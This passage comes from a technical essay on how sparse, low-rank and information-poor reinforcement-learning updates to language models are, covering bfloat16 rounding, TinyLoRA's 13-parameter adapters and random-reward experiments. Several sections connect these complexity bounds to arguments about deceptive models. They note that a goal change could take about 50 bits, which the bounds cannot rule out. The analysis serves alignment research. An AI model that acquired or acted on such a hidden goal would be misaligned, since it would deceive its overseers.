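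Whether the first 77 steps are kept depends on the software. Many systems keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small steps add up, and round it to bfloat16 for the network's computations. If a system instead adds each step directly to bfloat16 weights, rounding can erase all 78 steps. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that this kind of training needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

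In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured how many weights changed at each step while training five models of up to 7 billion weights with GRPO at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Rounding is likely to hide a single update of that size unless the weight's magnitude is below about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger. More weights changed as the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, as expected if rounding hides small updates.

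These results also change how to interpret Mukherjee and colleagues' earlier finding, which described 72% of the weights in a PRIME run as never updated. If gradients are as dense in PRIME as they are in GRPO, nearly all of those weights received gradients, but the updates were too small to change the stored values.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights the same updates changed in several number formats. When they trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model with GRPO, a typical update changed 99.5% of the weights in the 32-bit master copy, 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The results were nearly the same when they trained the model as an agent, with 99.7% of the weights changing in the 32-bit copy and 0.7% in bfloat16.

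### Learning rate, data and length of training

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested instead that few weights change mainly because the model is trained on answers it was already likely to give, which require little change. In their measurements, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

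However, these comparisons partly rely on released models, whose developers may have used different learning rates. The distillation experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* varied the learning rate and the source of the answers separately. At a learning rate of 10^(−5), 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same, and at five times that rate only 52% to 60% did. When the learning rates were equal, training on the student's own answers never changed fewer weights than training on the teacher's.

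The reward-training experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky support the same conclusion. When GRPO reused answers from versions of the model up to 31 steps old, over 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step. They also found that learning rates above about five millionths made reinforcement learning unstable. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates higher learning rates, which may explain much of the difference in sparsity between the two methods. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports that a more cautious kind of supervised fine-tuning also gives sparse updates in robot-control models, if changes below 0.1% of a weight's size are ignored.

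If small steps gradually add up, the number of changed weights should grow during training. Wu and colleagues found that it does in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights trained with PPO. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell and then seemed to level off at around 80%. Of the reinforcement-learning models listed by Zhu and colleagues, the two with the lowest shares of unchanged weights, 36% and 38%, are versions of a model that had a long training run of over 3,000 steps. The number of steps alone doesn't determine the share, though, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, still had 86% of its weights unchanged after 8,000 steps.

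### Same places, different directions

When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork that reinforcement learning trains.

But two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of separately trained maths models and found that the updates in each pair were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. Averaging the weights of two reward-trained models produced a model that was less accurate on GSM8K than the originals were on average, while merging two supervised models raised accuracy.

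Rounding could produce this combination. All runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, and changes to small weights are the most likely to survive rounding, whichever direction each run moves them. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights form stripes along the rows and columns of a matrix. Rounding would explain this only if small weights or large updates are also arranged in stripes.

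The lack of a shared direction is also weak evidence against a shared solution. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. If most of each update is harmless random movement, as it must be in evolution strategies with 30 copies, two runs could share the small part that affects performance and still have a similarity close to zero. However, the poor results of averaging suggest that the runs don't share everything.

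### What is left in 32 bits

Reinforcement learning changes nearly all the weights when they are measured in 32-bit precision, so the claim that it trains a small subnetwork is not true of the training process itself. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training and storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity without improving task performance. Zhu and colleagues also removed most of it by raising the learning rate.

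The sparsity is still real for a model that runs in bfloat16, because it computes with the rounded weights, and most of these are identical to the base model's. But the share of weights that change depends on the number format, which has no obvious connection to the simplicity of what the model learned. Two copies of a policy stored in different formats could behave almost identically, even if 99% of the weights changed in one and 20% in the other.

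In 32-bit precision, the changes are still small and leave the main patterns of the weight matrices mostly intact. This fits with the low KL divergence from the base model, but a small change is not necessarily a simple one. For example, small, truly random noise added to every weight has no short description.

### Does a sparse update have a short description?

The connection between sparsity and simplicity can be made exact. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning and ℓ(Δ) the length in bits of some complete description of the update. Then

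K(θ₁ | θ₀) ≤ ℓ(Δ) + constant

The proof is a program that takes the base weights as an input not counted in its length, reads the description, makes the changes and outputs the result. Adding a few instructions to run the network with its new weights gives the same limit, with a slightly larger constant, on the complexity of the new policy given the base model.

A short description of the update therefore guarantees that the new model is simple relative to the base model. To describe a sparse update, one has to say which weights changed as well as what happened to them. If a share p of N weights changed and there is no pattern to which ones, naming them takes about

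N × [−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)] bits

If 20% of a model's 7 billion weights changed, specifying which ones takes 7 billion × 0.722, or about 5 billion bits. The table compares some possible updates to such a model. A "notch" is the distance from one bfloat16 value to the next.

| Update | Weights changed | Approximate description length |
|---|---|---|
| One weight gets a new value | 1 | 49 bits |
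| Every weight grows by 1% | All | A one-line instruction |
| A random 5% move one notch up or down | 350 million | 2.4 billion bits |
| A random 20% move one notch up or down | 1.4 billion | 6.5 billion bits |
| All move one notch up or down at random | 7 billion | 7 billion bits |
| All get arbitrary new values | 7 billion | 112 billion bits |

The random change to a fifth of the weights takes almost as many bits to describe as the random change to all of them, because its description must also list which weights changed. An update that makes every weight 1% larger is as dense as possible but also one of the simplest.

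Sparsity limits complexity somewhat, since 6.5 billion bits is only about 6% of what it takes to write out the whole model. But the argument about deceptive models may depend on a difference of around 50 bits between two goals, which is about what it takes to describe a change to a single weight. A limit of several billion bits is far too loose to help with a difference that small.

Patterns in the update can make the description shorter. For example, a compressor could use the list of changed weights from an earlier run. If it used only the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues measured between two seeds, this would shorten the encoding of the new list by only about 11%. Knowing the size of each base weight should help too, because small weights are more likely to change.

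Engineers have measured the size of real updates because they need to send new weights from the computers that train a model to those that generate its answers. Miahi and Belilovsky built a system that sends only the changed bfloat16 values, compresses them and reconstructs the new weights exactly. For a model with 7 billion weights, these messages averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full set of weights. An average message is still almost 900 million bits, even though it covers at most a few training steps.

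All these figures are upper limits on complexity, and the true values could be far lower. Someone who has the base model could reproduce the changes by rerunning the training, provided that the software gives exactly the same result each time. If the training set has 7,000 maths problems of 1,000 characters each, storing them as plain text takes about 56 million bits, which is about 1% of the bits needed to name the changed weights. The training program and its random seed add little. As with the seed lists of the evolved Atari networks, though, this limit applies to every policy that the run could have produced, simple or not.

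The change in the policy can also be much simpler than the change in the weights. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in a large model changes thousands of weights but not the model's outputs. The number of changed weights doesn't distinguish this update from one that gives the model a new goal.

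## The rank and information content of fine-tuning updates

Counting changed weights misses any pattern in the changes. If fine-tuning adds the same list of numbers to every row of a weight matrix, every weight may change, but the update is easy to describe. The rank of an update measures this kind of regularity. The singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, into a sum of simple parts:

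ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to its output. σ is its strength, and the strongest part comes first. The rank of ΔW is the number of parts with strength above zero.

Two findings about rank seem to conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in four models trained with reinforcement learning or related methods had an average rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. But in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest part of each matrix's update, added it to the base model and recovered nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

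### How one direction can be enough

A small example shows how both can be true. Take an update to a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, writing a semicolon between rows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first part has a strength of 4 and responds to the sum of the inputs. The second has a strength of 2 and responds to their difference. The update has rank 2, the maximum. If the rest of the network uses only the sum of the two outputs, removing the second part lowers the rank to 1 but doesn't change what the network computes, because that part always adds equal and opposite amounts to the two outputs. If the rest of the network used only the difference between the outputs, only the second part would matter.

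Rank is also sensitive to small changes in a matrix's entries. Changing one entry of [2 2; 2 2] from 2 to 2.01 raises the rank from 1 to 2. Rounding weights to bfloat16 makes many such small changes, so an update could have full rank even if training had moved each matrix in only a few directions.

The 99% figure from Cai and colleagues, however, is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If the base model scores 60% and the trained one 80%, a rank-1 model at 79.2% reaches 99% on this measure but recovers 96% of the gain. They also enlarged the strongest part of the update until it was as big as the whole. If that part held 4% of the update's squared size, they would have multiplied it by five. The experiment therefore shows that a good solution lies in that direction, but it doesn't show that the other parts of the original update did nothing. Several of the other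 strong parts also improved reasoning when tested alone, though by less.

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed more parts to recover their gains. Their updates were also ten to a hundred times larger.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the strongest part usually holds only a small share of the update's squared size. They then trained Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, replacing the accumulated update with its strongest part every ten steps. These models earned less reward in training than ordinary GRPO models but did almost as well on new problems. Ye and colleagues interpret the ordinary models' extra training reward as overfitting. If they are right, ordinary reward training adds complexity that helps little on new problems, so it does not by itself produce the simplest sufficient update.

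They also argue that the weaker parts of the update preserve other abilities. When they kept only the strongest part and enlarged it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's score for following instructions fell from 53% to 47% and its safety score from 87% to 82%. But the enlargement itself could have caused these drops. Testing the strongest part at its original size would help separate the two explanations.

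Their theoretical explanation is incomplete too. They point out that the gradient from each token is a rank-1 matrix, and that the full gradient averages these matrices. This is also true of supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain why the two methods differ.

### Low-rank updates in robot policies

The cause of low rank is clearer in robot policies. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models start with random noise and refine it over several steps into a short series of actions. A small component, which the paper calls the Timestep Modules, adjusts the network according to the current refinement step. This component receives no information about the image, the instruction or the robot's progress.

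Oh and colleagues counted the directions needed to account for 95% of an update's squared size, which excludes negligible ones. In the Timestep Modules, the count was 6 to 30 for reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning updates to the attention layers and MLPs still had high rank.

They then reset some of the trained components to their original weights. On ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, reinforcement learning had raised the success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. Keeping only the trained Timestep Modules gave 87.5%, while keeping only the trained attention layers and MLPs gave 49.4%. A change that does not depend on what the robot sees therefore produced almost all of the improvement, presumably because the rest of the network could already connect images to suitable movements. One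 model, GR00T N1.5, was an exception. On another benchmark, full training raised its success rate from 54.4% to 90.3%, but keeping only the trained Timestep Modules gave 61.3%.

The low rank seems to come from training at only a few refinement steps, not from learning from reward. Reinforcement learning trains the policy only at the few steps it uses when acting, whereas behaviour cloning normally samples steps from a continuous range. When Oh and colleagues restricted behaviour cloning to the same few steps, its updates also had low rank. This is unsurprising, because a matrix that receives only three different inputs gets a gradient of rank at most 3, whatever the objective. The total update can have a somewhat higher rank, because the matrix's inputs shift as earlier layers learn.

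### Training thirteen numbers

One can also restrict training to simple updates, rather than look for a simple part inside a finished update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing the original weights and learning a low-rank change to each matrix. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters to imitate reward-trained models. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model and matched the reward-trained models' accuracy on two maths benchmarks. But low-rank updates can still store a lot of information, since even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each.

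Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with an adapter called TinyLoRA. It works as follows:

1. Decompose each original weight matrix W and keep its two strongest parts. Their input patterns, output patterns and strengths form the fixed matrices V, U and S.
2. Generate several random 2-by-2 matrices, P₁, P₂ and so on, and keep them fixed.
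3. Train only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which set how much of each random matrix to use.

The new weights are

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Different weight matrices can share the same trained parameters, so the whole network can have as few as one trained parameter. Very few values are needed to specify the update, but before rounding it changes nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts.

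Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train small adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, starting from 76% accuracy. An adapter with one trainable parameter added about 4 points, one with 13 brought accuracy to 91%, and one with 120 brought it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

They also trained the adapters on harder maths problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each number of trained parameters.

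| Benchmark | None | 13 | 196 | 100,352 | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

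Thirteen parameters recover about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recover 87% of it. The share varies by benchmark. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and maths questions, 13 parameters recover only about a tenth of the gain.

Morris and colleagues give two starting scores for the same model on GSM8K, 76% in the first experiment and 88.2% in the table, so training 13 parameters adds either 15 points or fewer than 4. They took the table's scores for no training and for full fine-tuning from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier project that trained base models, but they describe their own model as instruction-tuned. The table's untrained scores may therefore belong to a different version of Qwen2.5, in which case part of the apparent gain would come from instruction tuning.

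An independent test supports this suspicion. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, measured 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500 for the base version, close to the untrained scores in the table. They also found that the instruction-tuned version gained little from reinforcement learning with adapters of any size. However, they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about a third of what Morris and colleagues allowed.

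### One bit per answer

Such small updates are usually said to work because rewards carry little information. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, and Morris and colleagues sampled four answers to each problem in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. If 90% of the answers were right, each reward would carry about 0.47 bits, for a total of about 42,000. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) reports a similar estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, in which 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most 320,000 bits.

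A worked example carries far more information than a reward. To imitate it, the model must learn to predict every token, including wording that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. If a 200-token solution takes half a bit per token to encode using the model's own predicted probabilities, it carries 100 bits. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning needs a larger update because it has to store these irrelevant details, while reward separates useful features from the rest.

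Pretraining supplies still more information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, roughly estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits per training token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would correspond to 30,000 bits of capacity, whereas an agent that writes 10,000 tokens and gets one right-or-wrong reward receives at most one bit.

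The argument leaves out that GRPO trains a model on its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning here used answers from elsewhere. The experiments on forgetting showed that this difference can matter a great deal. Training a 13-parameter adapter on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the reward signal and how much from the source of the answers.

### What 208 bits limit

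Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. For the base weights θ₀, the fixed random matrices P and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, the inequality from the discussion of sparse updates becomes

K(θ₁ | θ₀, P) ≤ 208 + constant

The constant covers a program that decomposes the base weights and assembles the update. That program may well be longer than 208 bits, but it is the same for every task. Listing which weights changed in a sparse update took billions of bits, so this limit is much tighter.

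The 208-bit limit applies only to models trained with this adapter. Full fine-tuning can reach a similar score with a different and much more complicated policy, so TinyLoRA's success shows that a simple solution exists, not that ordinary reward training finds it. The limit is also too large to rule out an unwanted goal. Carlsmith estimated that a pointer to one of a model's existing concepts takes about 50 bits, so the update could in principle hold four of them. This doesn't establish whether any setting of these 13 numbers would produce a given goal.

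Finding a good setting of the trained parameters may take even less information. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which scores a few candidate settings and uses the results to choose the next one. With up to four trained parameters, Bayesian optimisation passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers on average, enough to score roughly eight candidates, while GRPO used about 101,000. The gains were small, though. Bayesian optimisation raised accuracy by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH-500, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for GRPO.

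### Learning a skill or using one

A 26-byte update cannot hold much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer. In the experiments with random perturbations, much of the gain on GSM8K came from correcting the format of answers.

Another possibility is that small updates make a model more consistent. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 parameters of the base Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.9% to 79.7% when they sampled answers at a temperature of 1, but only from 88.0% to 88.7% with greedy decoding. The untrained model with greedy decoding did better than the trained one with sampling, so lowering the temperature could achieve much of what the update did in this case. Greater consistency doesn't explain every result, since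 the same training raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in maths, from 68.8% to 83.0%.

The effect also depends heavily on the model family. Training up to four parameters with GRPO improved Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

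Experiments with random rewards test more directly whether the model has to learn anything from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews results in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to correctness raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding incorrect answers produced large gains for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama or OLMo2.

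Researchers disagree about why random rewards produce gains. One explanation is that the model had memorised the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Another explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each policy change, reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. A third is that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong. Prompt format complicates these comparisons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change a Qwen-Math model's starting score.

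Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence that memorised answers are not the whole explanation. They tested OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, using one checkpoint from the end of its main pretraining and another from soon after it began a stage with more task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers and random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the answers, the later one improved by 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. The earlier checkpoint improved by 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%.

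The large gap between the average and the best run matters because choosing the best run uses information about which answers are correct, which random rewards do not contain. But choosing one of 16 runs supplies only 4 bits, far too little to teach arithmetic. The later checkpoint must already have had most of what it needed, although the task-focused data may have included similar problems.

The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

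These results weaken the argument that a small update is enough because a true reward carries only a few bits. If a model can gain 21 points from rewards that carry no information about correctness, those few bits can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that a pretrained model needs only a small change to produce useful behaviour.

### Harder and longer tasks

No one seems to have published a comparison of adapter sizes for language-model agents on long tasks. The maths results suggest that harder problems can need more trainable parameters. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B on difficult problems, its sampled accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 6.9 points with 4 trainable parameters, 16.9 with 256 and 28.5 with a LoRA adapter of 81 million.

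The number of reward bits doesn't by itself determine how large an update an agent needs. A 200-step task with one right-or-wrong reward at the end supplies no more information per episode than a single maths answer, while one with such a reward after each step could supply up to 200 bits. But an agent that lacks a necessary skill may need a large update in either case.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. Suppose full fine-tuning gives an agent a 99% chance of getting each step right and a tiny adapter gives it 98%. Over 100 independent steps, the first agent finishes without an error 37% of the time and the second only 13%. An adapter that recovers nearly all of the gain on short maths problems could therefore do much worse than full fine-tuning on long tasks.
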